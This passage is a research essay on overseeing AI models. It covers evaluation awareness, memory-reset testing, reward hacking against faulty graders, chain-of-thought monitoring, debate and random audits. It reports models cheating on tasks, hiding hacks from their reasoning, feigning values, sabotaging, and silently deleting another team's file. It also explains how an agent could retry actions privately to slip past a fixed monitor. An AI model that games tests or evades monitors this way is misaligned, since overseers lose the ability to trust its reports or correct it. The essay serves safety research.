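Williams and colleagues' own remedy is to build tests from real conversations that users had with an earlier model. They remove details that identify the user, cut the conversation off after one of the user's messages, and have the new model write the next reply. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of these simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones. That gap is about a quarter of a percentage point, whereas the gap for traditional tests is more than 93 points. A better detector than GPT-5.2 might find a larger gap.

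The method also forecasts how often a released model will misbehave. In 13 comparisons, the rate of some misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models. The simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, while OpenAI's collection of deliberately difficult prompts did so in 7. Exact rates were harder to predict, and for GPT-5.4 the simulation was on average no better than assuming the same rates as the previous model. Its worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. Differences between the simulated and real environments seem to explain most of that error.

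Agents are harder to test this way because their next step depends on files and websites that may have changed. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems would risk the harm that the test is meant to forecast. Williams and colleagues instead had another model imitate the tools, then asked GPT-5.4 to tell real continuations from simulated ones. When the imitating model had little help, its simulation fooled GPT-5.4 in 11.6% of cases. When it had the original conversation, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, and records of past tool use, the rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The honeypot developers had also removed the differences that attackers of the time were looking for, so this test needs repeating with each stronger model.

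Realism depends on access to private conversations, which raises privacy concerns and excludes outsiders. Forecasts based on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's recent data. The simulated conversations, like any random sample, will also usually miss very rare failures.

Developers can add tests based on rare situations that have already gone wrong. OpenAI built tests from incidents involving a model that worked on long tasks inside the company, and found that improving the model's results on these tests led to safer behaviour in real use. But Vojta argues that the situations that matter most would cost too much to stage. A model that finds itself in control of a power grid, with months of consistent records and thousands of people responding to its actions, can reasonably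 conclude that nobody would fake all that for a test.

### Tests the model cannot remember

A tester may not need a perfect disguise if the model can't remember earlier tests. *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) analyses a developer who runs an AI through N tests that look just like the real task, and resets its memory each time. The developer deploys the AI only if it behaves well in every test. The AI knows these rules but never knows whether it is in a test.

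Suppose the AI is misaligned. It gains R if it misbehaves in the real task, loses 1 if it behaves well there, and gets 0 if the developer never deploys it. If it always misbehaves, it fails the first test. If it always behaves well, it passes but also behaves well in the real task, and loses 1. Its best plan is to behave well with some probability p each time. It passes all N tests with probability p^N, so its expected payoff is

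p^N × [R(1 − p) − p]

This is highest when

p = N/(N + 1) × R/(R + 1)

If R is 9, the results are as follows.

| Tests | Chance of behaving well each time | Chance of passing every test | Chance of being deployed and misbehaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 45% | 25% |
| 10 | 82% | 13% | 2.4% |
| 100 | 89% | 0.001% | 0.0001% |

An AI that could recognise the tests would pass all of them and misbehave whenever the task was real. If it can't recognise them, resetting its memory before each test makes repeated testing more effective, because it must risk failing each test to have any chance of misbehaving in the real task.

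The number of tests required grows with the prize. If R is 999, a misaligned AI behaves well so reliably that it takes about 3,600 tests to bring its chance of passing below 1%. A program can run that many, but rejecting an AI after one failure becomes a problem. The analysis assumes that a well-meaning AI never fails and that the developer judges every test correctly. A well-meaning AI that failed one test in 1,000 by accident would have less than a 3% chance of passing all 3,600. The developer could tolerate a few failures, but then a misaligned AI could also fail a few tests without being rejected.

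Chen and colleagues also consider an AI that sees imperfect clues about whether it is in a test. Enough tests will still expose it, as long as every clue it could see in the real task also appears in tests with probability above some minimum m. After at least one of the possible clues, a misaligned AI must misbehave with probability at least 1/(R + 1), because otherwise it would expect to lose by being deployed. Each test therefore has at least an m/(R + 1) chance of catching it. If m is 1% and R is 9, that chance is one in 1,000, so about 3,000 tests give a 95% chance of exposure. If m is one in a million, the same chance of exposure takes about 30 million tests.

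The power grid in Vojta's argument breaks this condition. If no test resembles it, m is zero, and a misaligned AI can behave well everywhere else and misbehave only there. Disguising more tests as ordinary work wouldn't help, because the AI would recognise the real opportunity without needing to detect the tests.

Resetting memory also has drawbacks. Customers want assistants that remember last week's work, and any note that survives from one session to the next may help a model work out whether it is being tested. A reset also doesn't erase what the model learned about tests in training. If the AI keeps its memory, the developer can instead draw the number of tests at random, but must then deploy the AI when the draw requires it. Chen and colleagues prove that a developer who can't make a binding promise to do so gains nothing from the tests.

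Disguised tests will probably suit tasks that a developer can simulate convincingly and judge accurately, such as proving a mathematical conjecture, but probably not long projects with great economic value. If an opportunity to misbehave is too expensive to stage, the developer has to limit what the model can do in that situation, because no test has shown how the model would behave there.

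## Training an AI against a fallible grader

Disguised tests examine a model that training has already shaped. Training relies on a grader's scores, so the grader's mistakes can change how the model behaves. Here the overseer's opponent is the training process, which makes outputs with above-average scores more likely and the rest less likely, regardless of why they received those scores.

Reward hacking means earning a high reward without completing the intended task. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) explains that training reinforces a hack just as it would a real solution. The paper studies a common type of training task, in which a model must fix a bug in a real software project. Developers copy the project, revert the copy to just before the fix, and score the model with tests that the original fix passes. A model can earn the reward by deleting tests, writing code that recognises the test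 inputs, or exiting early with a success signal. It can also search the copy for the original fix, which may still be there because developers usually copy the project's whole history.

### A fault in one output out of 100,000

Suppose a grader wrongly gives full marks to a kind of bad output that the model produces once in 100,000 tries. Someone who checks 1,000 random outputs before training has a 1% chance of seeing an example. Raising that chance to 95% would take 300,000 checks, or 10,000 hours at two minutes each. A training run of 10 million outputs would include about 100 examples, even if they never became more common, and would reinforce the behavior each time.

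In practice, the bad output becomes more common. If each round of training doubles its odds and it makes up 1% of outputs after ten rounds, it will make up more than half after 17.

A hack spreads faster during training when the model rarely solves the task honestly. If the model already solves a task honestly 90% of the time, a hack that earns the full mark of 1 beats the average score by only 0.1. If the model solves it 1% of the time, the hack beats the average by 0.99, so training reinforces the hack about ten times as strongly. A model is therefore most likely to learn to cheat from tasks it can't yet do, which are also the ones developers most want it to learn.

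A fault in the grader also becomes easier to find as the model exploits it more often. Once 1% of outputs exploit it, 300 random checks have a 95% chance of including an example, so checking throughout the run works much better than checking the grader once beforehand. But by then the model has learned to exploit the fault, so the developer has to repair the grader and return to an earlier version of the model, which wastes the training in between.

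Checkers can also focus on high-scoring outputs. If a hack appears in one in 100,000 outputs but always scores in the top 1%, it makes up one in 1,000 of those, and checking 1,000 of them gives a 63% chance of finding it. Focusing on high scores helps much less when the grader only passes or fails each output, and it requires checkers to recognise a hack. In 2025 OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* described manual monitoring as the only general strategy against reward hacking so far, and judged it unlikely to scale as agents' actions became more complex.

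### Faults that training doesn't reach

An attacker who learns of a flaw in a grader can exploit it directly, but training can reinforce only what the model actually produces. If a model would produce some hack once in 10^15 outputs, a training run of 10 million outputs has a one in 100 million chance of producing it. A grader can therefore have a serious flaw that does no harm until developers use that grader to train a different model.

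*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, preliminary work by Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, found that training a model on documents about Claude's tendency to reward hack could make hacking more or less common. The documents discussed hacking but did not demonstrate it.

How soon a model finds ways to fool its grader also depends on how well the model reasons. *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on an Anthropic safety report, describes hacks that the company had not seen in earlier models. In one, the model measured the same code repeatedly in the hope of a good result, and wrote "Try 8 more runs to get a lucky low". If the measurements follow a bell curve, the best of nine will on average beat a typical one by about 1.5 standard deviations, even if the code has not improved. A model that can work out how its grader operates will find such tricks much sooner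 than it would through random variation.

Training may also produce a model that has high scores as a goal. OpenAI calls this reward-seeking, which it defines as a model representing its grader and acting on what it believes the grader rewards. Such a model might seek approval for its own sake, or to avoid modification and so protect some other objective. The comparison with a burglar would then apply again, because the model could aim for a fault it had never tried before.

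### Selecting the best of n

A developer can also use a grader without training, by having the model produce n outputs and keeping the highest-scoring one. This method, called best-of-n, is a simple way to measure how strongly a selection process optimizes for its grader's score.

Let u be the fraction of the model's outputs that a given output outscores. For a random output, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n, its probability density is n × u^(n−1). The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, is the average of the logarithm of that density over the selected outputs. If no scores tie, it comes to

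ln n − (n − 1)/n

This optimisation pressure is 1.4 for the best of 10 attempts, 3.6 for the best of 100 and 8.2 for the best of 10,000. A thousandfold increase in attempts, from 10 to 10,000, multiplies it by less than six.

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the effect of this pressure in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Having people judge every output would have been too expensive, so they treated the scores of one large grader as the truth and trained other graders to imitate it. As they selected harder for an imitation's score, that score kept rising, while the true score rose at first and then fell. This is over-optimisation. For best-of-n, the true improvement roughly followed

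d × (a − b × d)

where d is the square root of the divergence, and a and b depend on the grader. As an illustration, if a is 1 and b is 0.2, the improvement is 0.90 for the best of 10. It peaks at 1.25 for the best of about 1,400, then drops to 1.14 for the best of 100,000. Larger imitation graders, and ones trained on more examples, held up better.

These curves come from models that are small by current standards, so the numbers don't apply to today's larger ones. Best-of-n also exploits a grader's faults less than training does, because it leaves the model unchanged. With the fault from the earlier example, the highest-graded of 100 outputs is bad about 0.1% of the time, and the next 100 outputs are no worse.

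### What else a model learns from cheating

A model trained against a faulty grader may learn other bad behavior besides exploiting the grader. In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported giving a model knowledge of reward hacks, through documents or prompts, and then training it on coding tasks the company actually used. The model learned to hack, as they expected. It also began to cooperate with malicious people, feign good values, and attempt sabotage, including of the study's own code. Ordinary safety training on chats made it behave well in chats but not when it worked as an agent.

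*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* repeated the experiment with models and tools that anyone can download. Hacking appeared consistently, but serious misbehaviour elsewhere appeared unreliably and only in some tests. The wider effect therefore seems to be real but to depend on details that nobody has identified.

One of Anthropic's remedies, called inoculation prompting, was to tell the model during training that hacking was acceptable in that setting. This reduced the spread of bad behaviour to other settings, but it doesn't repair the grader, and the model still learns to hack.

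Released models now vary widely in how often they cheat. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which opened in December 2026, reports agents' average cheating rate on ordinary tasks across 25 scenarios, which the firm keeps private so they stay out of training data. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives rates of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using, and finished without reporting it.

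The low rates suggest that developers can do a lot about reward hacking, though the test doesn't show which of their methods worked. The margins of error are wide. For Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%, the range was 1.2% to 7.8%. Some scores may also be low because the models recognised that they were being tested. In a quick experiment on a single task, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) found that adding a line saying the task measured agents' behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7%. Graders that check for cheating also make mistakes, and the AI Security Institute treats its figures as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss cases. Even a true rate of 0.8% would mean 80,000 cases in 10 million tasks.

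### Keeping monitors out of the reward

Models often mention a hack in the reasoning they write before answering, but penalising them for it may teach them to hack without mentioning it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) estimates the effect of training pressure on the written reasoning, using a small earlier run that was not part of any released model. In the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26% during training, while hacking-related words in its reasoning fell by 61%. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

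If signs of hacking in the solutions track the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. The model mentioned about 89 of the first 100 and 80 of the later 126. An overseer who counted only the mentioned hacks would have recorded a 10% fall while the true number rose by 26%. In a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the drop in mentions.

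The remedy is to score only what the model does, not its reasoning. *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes an experiment that did this in its reinforcement learning, on the grounds that scoring the reasoning risks teaching a model to trick its grader. The drawback is that developers who can see cheating in the reasoning can't simply train it away, and have to find the fault in the grader or abandon the run.

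Abandoning runs that the monitor flags also selects for models that evade it, but much more weakly than training against it does. Suppose half of all training runs produce a model that cheats, and a monitor that played no part in training catches 90% of those without false alarms. A developer who keeps the first run to pass has a 9% chance of ending up with a cheating model, down from 50%. If 99% of runs produce a cheating model, the chance is still 91%, because the cheating models the monitor misses outnumber the honest ones. A monitor kept out of training is therefore most useful when cheating is already fairly uncommon. It also becomes less useful if developers consult it too often, as a reused test set does.

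### Limiting the search

Developers can reduce over-optimisation by stopping training early, or by subtracting from the reward a penalty that grows as the model drifts from its starting point. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that the penalty acted much like stopping early, and did not measurably improve the true score for a given amount of drift. Either way, the developer gives up some real progress, and needs a better grader than the one used in training to know where true quality peaks.

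A limit on total drift doesn't control which outputs become more common. Choosing the best of six outputs has a divergence of 0.96 and picks a one-in-100,000 fault about six times in 100,000. Training with the same divergence, but concentrated entirely on that fault, could raise it to 11% of outputs. The limit would stop the fault from taking over completely, but that much cheating would still be unsafe.

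The penalty can also make hacking harder to see. When *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment* added one, the models still learned to hack, but their reasoning falsely described solving the problem properly. This may be because reasoning makes up most of the text a model writes, so a model can avoid most of the penalty by keeping its reasoning close to the original model's. Without the penalty, the models misbehaved more outside the training tasks, so a developer may have to choose between less misbehaviour and more honest reasoning.

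*MONA* (2025), by Sebastian Farquhar, Vikrant Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind, limits how far back in a task the credit for a result can go. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a high score at the end rewards every earlier step that helped produce it, including steps that set up a hack. With MONA, an overseer scores each step by how sensible it looks as part of a plan, and later results add nothing to that step's reward.

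In one MONA experiment, a model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training rewarded it when the program passed, so it learned to write tests that were easy to pass. MONA removed that incentive by rewarding the tests only for how good the overseer judged them to be. Judging each step by itself protects against multi-step hacks, even ones the overseer wouldn't have recognised.

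However, a single step can still fool the overseer. The model also has no incentive to learn a good strategy whose value the overseer can't foresee, so it may do worse on tasks where it could have surpassed people. Overseeing each step also takes more judgements. If 10 million tasks have 20 steps each, somebody has to approve 200 million steps instead of checking 10 million results. In practice another model would have to do most of the approving, and the same kind of search could find its faults.

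### Teaching reasons instead of test cases

Developers who discover a bad behaviour often train against examples of it. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried this at Anthropic with the company's scenarios about blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts of very similar scenarios in which the model resisted the temptation. Its rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%.

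The team had used a language model to pick out the good transcripts. When they instead used the preference model that normally supplied rewards in training, the results were even worse. They suspect this grader was poorly calibrated about what good behaviour looked like in such situations.

Training on transcripts in which the model also explained its ethical reasoning lowered the rate to about 3%, and a larger set lowered it to about 1%. But training on cases like the test did not improve results on separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which reached a blackmail rate near zero through such training, still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. For an overseer, such training can be worse than none, because the test no longer reveals the misbehavior even though most of it remains.

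Kutasov and colleagues had more success training on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. These conversations are very different from the test, where the model itself has to act. A model trained on 3 million tokens of them did as well on the test as one trained on 85 million tokens of test-like cases, and it also did better on an older version of the audit. This is encouraging evidence that the model learned something general, though all the audits cover a finite set of failures.

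The method depends heavily on the quality of the advice. Claude Sonnet 4 itself reviewed each answer and rewrote it to match Anthropic's written principles for Claude. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19% instead of about 1%. A developer therefore needs clear principles and a model good enough to apply them, and any misjudgement in the rewriting goes into the training data.

Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that teaching reasons would stop a model from learning to hack when its training tasks reward it. Developers still have to find those tasks and repair their graders. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers some help with finding them. It describes a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. If the framework works on full-scale training runs, developers could trace a rise in cheating to its source instead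 of reading millions of outputs.

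## Spot checks that hold against unlimited attempts

A training run finds the faults in a fixed grader because it can make millions of attempts, but some random checks stay reliable no matter how many attempts an adversary makes. One such check needs little more than paper ballots, dice and a calculator.

### An election checked with 96 ballots

A risk-limiting audit tests whether the reported winner of an election really won. Auditors compare randomly chosen paper ballots with the machines' record of them. They stop once the evidence is strong enough, and count every ballot by hand if it never is. The risk limit is the largest chance that they stop early when the reported winner actually lost, whether through fraud or a programming error. Lindeman and Stark (2012), in *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits*, describe a version that works roughly as follows:

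1. Officials fix the machines' reading of every ballot, ideally by publishing it.
2. People roll dice in public. A published program turns the result into a list of ballot numbers.
3. Auditors fetch those ballots and compare each one with the machines' reading.
4. If they have checked enough ballots for the number of errors found, they stop. Otherwise they draw more.

In Lindeman and Stark's example, 10,000 people voted, 4,000 of them for the winner and 3,500 for the runner-up. If the runner-up really won, the machines must have overstated the winner's lead by at least 500 votes. Misreading one ballot overstates it by at most two votes, when a vote for the runner-up becomes a vote for the winner. At least 250 ballots, or 2.5%, must therefore be wrong. The chance that n random draws miss them all is at most

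(1 − 0.025)^n

which is 8.8% for 96 ballots. The number 96 comes from a simple rule for a 10% risk limit. If the winner's lead is a fraction m of the ballots cast, auditors can stop after 4.8/m ballots without an error. One ballot that overstates the lead by a single vote raises the requirement from 96 to 124, and one that overstates it by two votes raises it to 236.

The rule doesn't depend on the number of voters, so 96 ballots would also be enough for ten million voters and the same 5% lead. A 0.2% lead would require 2,400. According to Verified Voting's *What is a risk-limiting audit?*, even close contests can usually be audited without a full hand count. Lowering the risk takes little extra work. In the example, checking 273 ballots would reduce the chance of missing the fraud to 0.1%.

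The readings must be published before the ballots to check are drawn. The published readings are a commitment, a record that nobody can later alter without detection. A cheat who already knew which 96 ballots would be checked could record those correctly and falsify 250 others. Because the record comes first, the cheat has to choose the 250 without knowing which ballots will be checked, and every choice has the same chance of escaping. More computing power doesn't help, and neither does studying earlier audits, because the dice are rolled again for each audit.

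The audit's chance of catching fraud also depends on how many ballots were changed. If changing a single ballot could change the winner, drawing 96 of the 10,000 ballots would find that ballot only about 1% of the time.

With a 10% risk limit, someone who falsified the results of ten elections could still have up to a 65% chance of getting at least one wrong result past the auditors. But each failed attempt leads to a full hand count, so they can't quietly try again in the same election.

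All this requires paper records that nobody has tampered with. Without good evidence of that, Lindeman and Stark warn, an audit "might be mere theater". Officials also need a precise inventory of where each ballot is, and machines that report how they read it. If the machines can't do that, auditors can only poll the ballots to see who is ahead. When the winner has 52% of the vote, polling takes an average of 3,860 ballots, whereas comparing ballots with machine readings would take about 120 in a two-candidate race.

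### Missing pieces of a file

Unlike election fraud, damage to a file doesn't have to be large to matter. Suppose a backup service stores a file in a million pieces and has lost one, which held the record of an important payment. Checking twenty pieces at random would reveal the loss 0.002% of the time.

The owner can fix this by encoding the file before handing it over. Suppose the file is two numbers, 3 and 5. They are the first two points on a straight line whose next two points are 7 and 9. If the owner stores all four, any two are enough to redraw the line and recover the file. For longer files, the owner can use a curve in the same way. A file of a million pieces becomes two million, and any million of those are enough to rebuild the rest.

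The service now has to lose more than half of the encoded pieces before even one original piece becomes unrecoverable. After a loss that large, each random check has less than a 50% chance of landing on a surviving piece, so the chance that all 20 checks do is less than (1/2)^20, or about one in a million. The code helps by ensuring that any unrecoverable loss is large, not by making the checks more thorough.

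To keep the service from inventing a missing piece, the owner also needs a commitment, which is a short fingerprint of all the pieces, computed before handing the file over. The service returns each piece with about 20 hashes that link it to the fingerprint. In *PORs* (2007), Juels and Kaliski developed schemes of this kind, called proofs of retrievability, in which a backup service proves, without sending the whole file, that the owner can recover it. With the code described here, the file takes up twice the space, and changing one original piece means recalculating all the added ones.

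Published data are harder to check than stored data. *Fraud and Data Availability Proofs* (Al-Bassam, Sonnino and Buterin, 2018) uses random sampling to let people with small computers check that a blockchain, a shared public ledger, has published its latest records. Unlike a backup service that has lost half the pieces, a publisher that is hiding data still has all of it, so it can wait for a reader's 20 requests and release only those pieces. The protection comes from many readers sharing what they receive. With two million pieces, it would take about 70,000 readers making 20 random checks each to collect half of them. The scheme therefore assumes a minimum number of honest participants who pass data on, and it relies on people who hold the full data to raise the alarm if the publisher breaks the rules.

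A similar method works for mathematical proofs. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) cite a theorem about probabilistically checkable proofs. If a computer can verify a solution in a reasonable time, someone can rewrite the solution so that a checker who reads three randomly chosen bits has a fixed chance of noticing if it is wrong. Repeating the check makes the chance of missing an error as small as the checker likes. But the theorem does not apply if verification involves consulting something that has no mathematical definition, such as a person's judgement.

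### When the prover draws the checks

These checks need somebody to make the draw after the commitment, which is inconvenient for a proof that strangers should be able to verify years later. In 1986 Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir proposed that the prover hash the commitment and use the result as the random draw. Anyone can repeat the calculation, and the prover can't know the draw before committing.

However, the prover can make a commitment, see the draw, and discard both if the draw is unfavourable, without anyone else learning of the failed attempt. By the earlier formula for repeated attempts, if a false proof passes with chance e per try, the chance of success within Q tries is about Qe, as long as Qe is small.

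Suppose a backup service has lost slightly more than half of an encoded file and fills the gaps with junk. It fingerprints its disks and hashes the fingerprint to choose 20 pieces to show. If an outside auditor picked the 20 pieces at random, the service would have less than one chance in a million of passing. But because the service draws its own checks, it can change a little of the junk to get a new fingerprint and a new draw. It can expect to pass after about a million tries, which would take about one second for a program making a million tries a second.

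Private retries could defeat an election audit as well. In 2011 auditors in Merced County, California, published readings of 7,120 ballots and then checked 198 of them, all of which matched. The four people present each contributed two digits to the random draw. If the last person had been dishonest, had known the other six digits, and had been able to run the selection program privately, they could have tested 100 possible draws. Each draw would have had about a 6.8% chance of missing a fraud just large enough to change the mayoral result, so there would have been a 99.9% chance that at least one of the 100 missed it. Rolling dice prevents this because nobody chooses the numbers.

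The usual remedy is to make e tiny. For the simplest proofs, *The quantum security of Fiat-Shamir in Σ-protocols* gives an explicit query bound, like those for ciphers, of (q + 1)/2^λ, where q is the number of hashes the cheat computes and λ is a security setting in bits. With λ = 128, a program computing a trillion hashes a second for a century has about one chance in 100 quadrillion of succeeding. The backup service could reach a similar level of security by showing 128 pieces instead of 20, but an e of 8.8%, as in the election example, would offer almost no protection.

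Proofs with several rounds need more care. Suppose a false proof must pass ten rounds and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing each. Against a live checker, it succeeds once in 10^30 attempts. But a prover who draws its own challenges can retry the first round until it passes, keep that result, and move on to the second. Passing all ten rounds this way takes only about 10,000 tries.

These calculations assume that a hash is as unpredictable as dice. In *How to Prove False Statements* (2025), Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov showed that this assumption can fail for a standard method of proving that a program produced a certain output. A hash function is also a program, so the program being checked can run it and compute in advance which challenge the prover will face. They built programs for which a prover can "prove" a false output without lucky retries, so a smaller e doesn't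 help. They also showed how to add this weakness to any program without changing its behavior.

Earlier attacks of this kind had worked only on proof methods designed to fail. In *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, Schneier calls the result exciting in theory but considers the new situations "still highly contrived" and doesn't expect practical attacks to follow. That seems reasonable when a trusted person writes the program, but is less reassuring when the prover writes it. Choosing the checks with outside randomness, drawn after the prover has committed, would stop both this attack and private retries.

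### Letting an opponent choose the step

A legal contract may contain 10,000 passages, with one ruinous fault in a single passage. Twenty random checks would find it 0.2% of the time, and no encoding can spread the fault across the other passages. In AI debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, a second AI system looks for the fault, and a judge settles the dispute.

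In doubly-efficient debate (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), one debater, A, writes out the whole argument in steps that a person could check. The other, B, points to one step that it says is wrong. The judge checks only that step, and B wins if it is wrong. A sound argument has no wrong step for B to point to, and an honest B can find the fault in an unsound one with little more work than it would take to solve the problem. The honest side wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and the number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the argument.

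*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) assumes all-powerful debaters and shows that the judge needs to read only log2(s) + 3 bits for a calculation of s steps. For about a million steps, that is 23 bits, of which 20 locate the disputed step and three give its result and its two inputs.

People don't always agree about a step, so in another version A predicts how raters would judge it. A might predict that 75% of raters would find a serious flaw in a certain medical study. If B disputes this, the judge asks raters and compares their answers with the prediction. The number of ratings still doesn't depend on the length of the argument, but it can be enormous. If a one-point shift in raters' opinions can shift the conclusion by one point, the constants in the 2023 proof require about 20 million ratings. Researchers rarely try to keep constants small in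 such proofs, so a practical version might need far fewer.

Debate replaces the random draw with an opponent who must be able and willing to find the fault. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object in *How to Avoid Debate* that debate requires two systems of equal ability, one of which is truthful. Two copies of the same model are equally able, but they may share blind spots.

### Faults that nobody can locate

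*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an argument that is short for an AI can become impossibly long when a person must be able to check each step. Instead of writing out every step, debaters can divide a claim into smaller claims, choose one, divide that, and continue until they reach something a person can judge. If each round halves the argument, twenty rounds are enough for a million steps.

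A dishonest debater can exploit this. Suppose A claims that the product of two very large primes is itself prime. A splits the possible factors into a lower and an upper range and claims that neither contains one. B can quickly test that the number isn't prime, but finding out which range contains a factor would mean factoring the number, which no known method can do in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer. B has to guess, so its choice becomes a random check that will probably miss such a small fraud. If both halves seem equally likely in each round, B has about one chance in a million of still following the false claim after 20 rounds.

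Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update* (2020). They think a judge could learn to recognise the prime-number trick, but in debates between people about physics questions, dishonest debaters could often build subtler arguments of the same kind. To stop debaters from changing their story, the rules let an opponent question a saved copy of the other debater. The copy didn't know which part of the argument the debate had moved to, so debaters had to commit to details early or risk contradicting themselves. This didn't help when neither side knew where the fault was. Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust only arguments in which a random search would find a fault, either because the argument is short or because it would take many faults to make it wrong.

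*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes an answer to this problem. The prover divides a claim into parts, and the estimator gives each part a probability of being true. The prover then picks a part, says whether its probability is too high or too low, and earns a reward that depends on how wrong the estimator was. If the prover splits the possible factors into four ranges, the estimator can give each a 25% chance of containing a factor. After five rounds, the estimator gives the remaining range a chance of about 0.1%. A prover who doesn't know where the factor is will almost always end up in a range without one, and can show only that the estimator was wrong by about 0.1 percentage points.

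An estimator can therefore defeat a false argument without finding the fault, using computing power comparable to the prover's. The computing power needed also includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of parts at each step. That factor is 4,096 for four parts and about a billion for ten, so each step must have few parts.

An honest prover can win only if the argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its parts have only a small effect on the conclusion. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. This argument is stable because at least a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be flawed to bring that share below half. If that many were flawed, 20 random checks of the favourable studies would find a flawed one 99.7% of the time. An argument with 1,000 steps that must all be right is unstable. Even if each step independently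 has a 99.9% chance of being right, the whole argument has only a 37% chance. The method rejects some correct arguments of this kind because it can't distinguish them from false ones.

Three additional authors found an error in the main theorem of an early version and fixed it by changing the definition of stability. The corrected version dates from July 2026.

Chen, Kalai and Xi use a similar condition to remove the opponent. If a conclusion would survive errors in any 1% of the human judgements behind it, the prover commits to all the judgements with a checksum, and the judge then checks a few hundred at random, however many there are. Asking several people each question and taking the majority answer can make a conclusion this robust, but it requires several times as many answers. Other researchers have proved that no method with a single prover works for every calculation, because some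 conclusions depend on every judgement being right.

### Debate in practice

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small models (1 to 8 billion parameters) to play prover and estimator on reading-comprehension questions. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's behaviour hardly changed. Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the game's incentives and the way models learn. But the provers often divided claims into unrelated parts, and Guan and Hou didn't test obfuscated arguments, so the result provides little evidence about how more capable models would do.

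A simpler kind of debate has worked better in training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on maths problems, with a weaker model as the judge. Without an opponent, the model learned to fool the judge, and its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while its rewards kept rising. With a critic arguing against each solution, accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed near that level for many more steps. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%. But when critiques had no length limit, the critic soon won almost every debate by writing long ones, which the judge favoured. Limiting critiques to 150 words or fewer prevented this but left less room for valid objections.

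The guarantees assume that the judge gets the final step right. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between two claims about unfamiliar technologies, such as mirror life. About half of the judges started with a mistaken belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, where guessing would score 50%. Hearing from one adviser didn't improve accuracy. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that may be due to chance. These were short general debates that didn't narrow the dispute to a single step, so the results don't contradict the theorems, but they show that a judge who reads a whole debate is much less reliable than an auditor reading a ballot.

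Stronger debaters may widen that gap. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four oversight games. In all four, the overseer succeeded less often as the overseen system became more capable.

### Which conditions AI behaviour meets

A spot check can withstand unlimited attempts if the adversary commits first, the sample is then drawn using a source the adversary can't control, and the adversary can't discard a bad draw and retry in private. The check also requires any fraud that matters to be large enough for a small sample to find, unless an opponent can point to it.

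A company can meet the first two conditions for an AI agent's past actions. It can fingerprint the agent's log as the work proceeds, on a machine the agent can't alter, and later draw a secret sample to audit. This establishes what the agent did but can't commit it to behaving the same way tomorrow.

Private retries are harder to prevent. Before acting, an agent can consider many versions of an action and choose the one most likely to pass. It can't test these versions against a random draw made after it acts, but it can test them against a fixed monitor that it can run or imitate, much as a prover can with a hash. If the monitor misses one bad action in ten, and each version has an independent chance of passing, the agent needs about ten tries. Monitors have error rates far above the 2^-128 that makes private retries harmless in cryptography.

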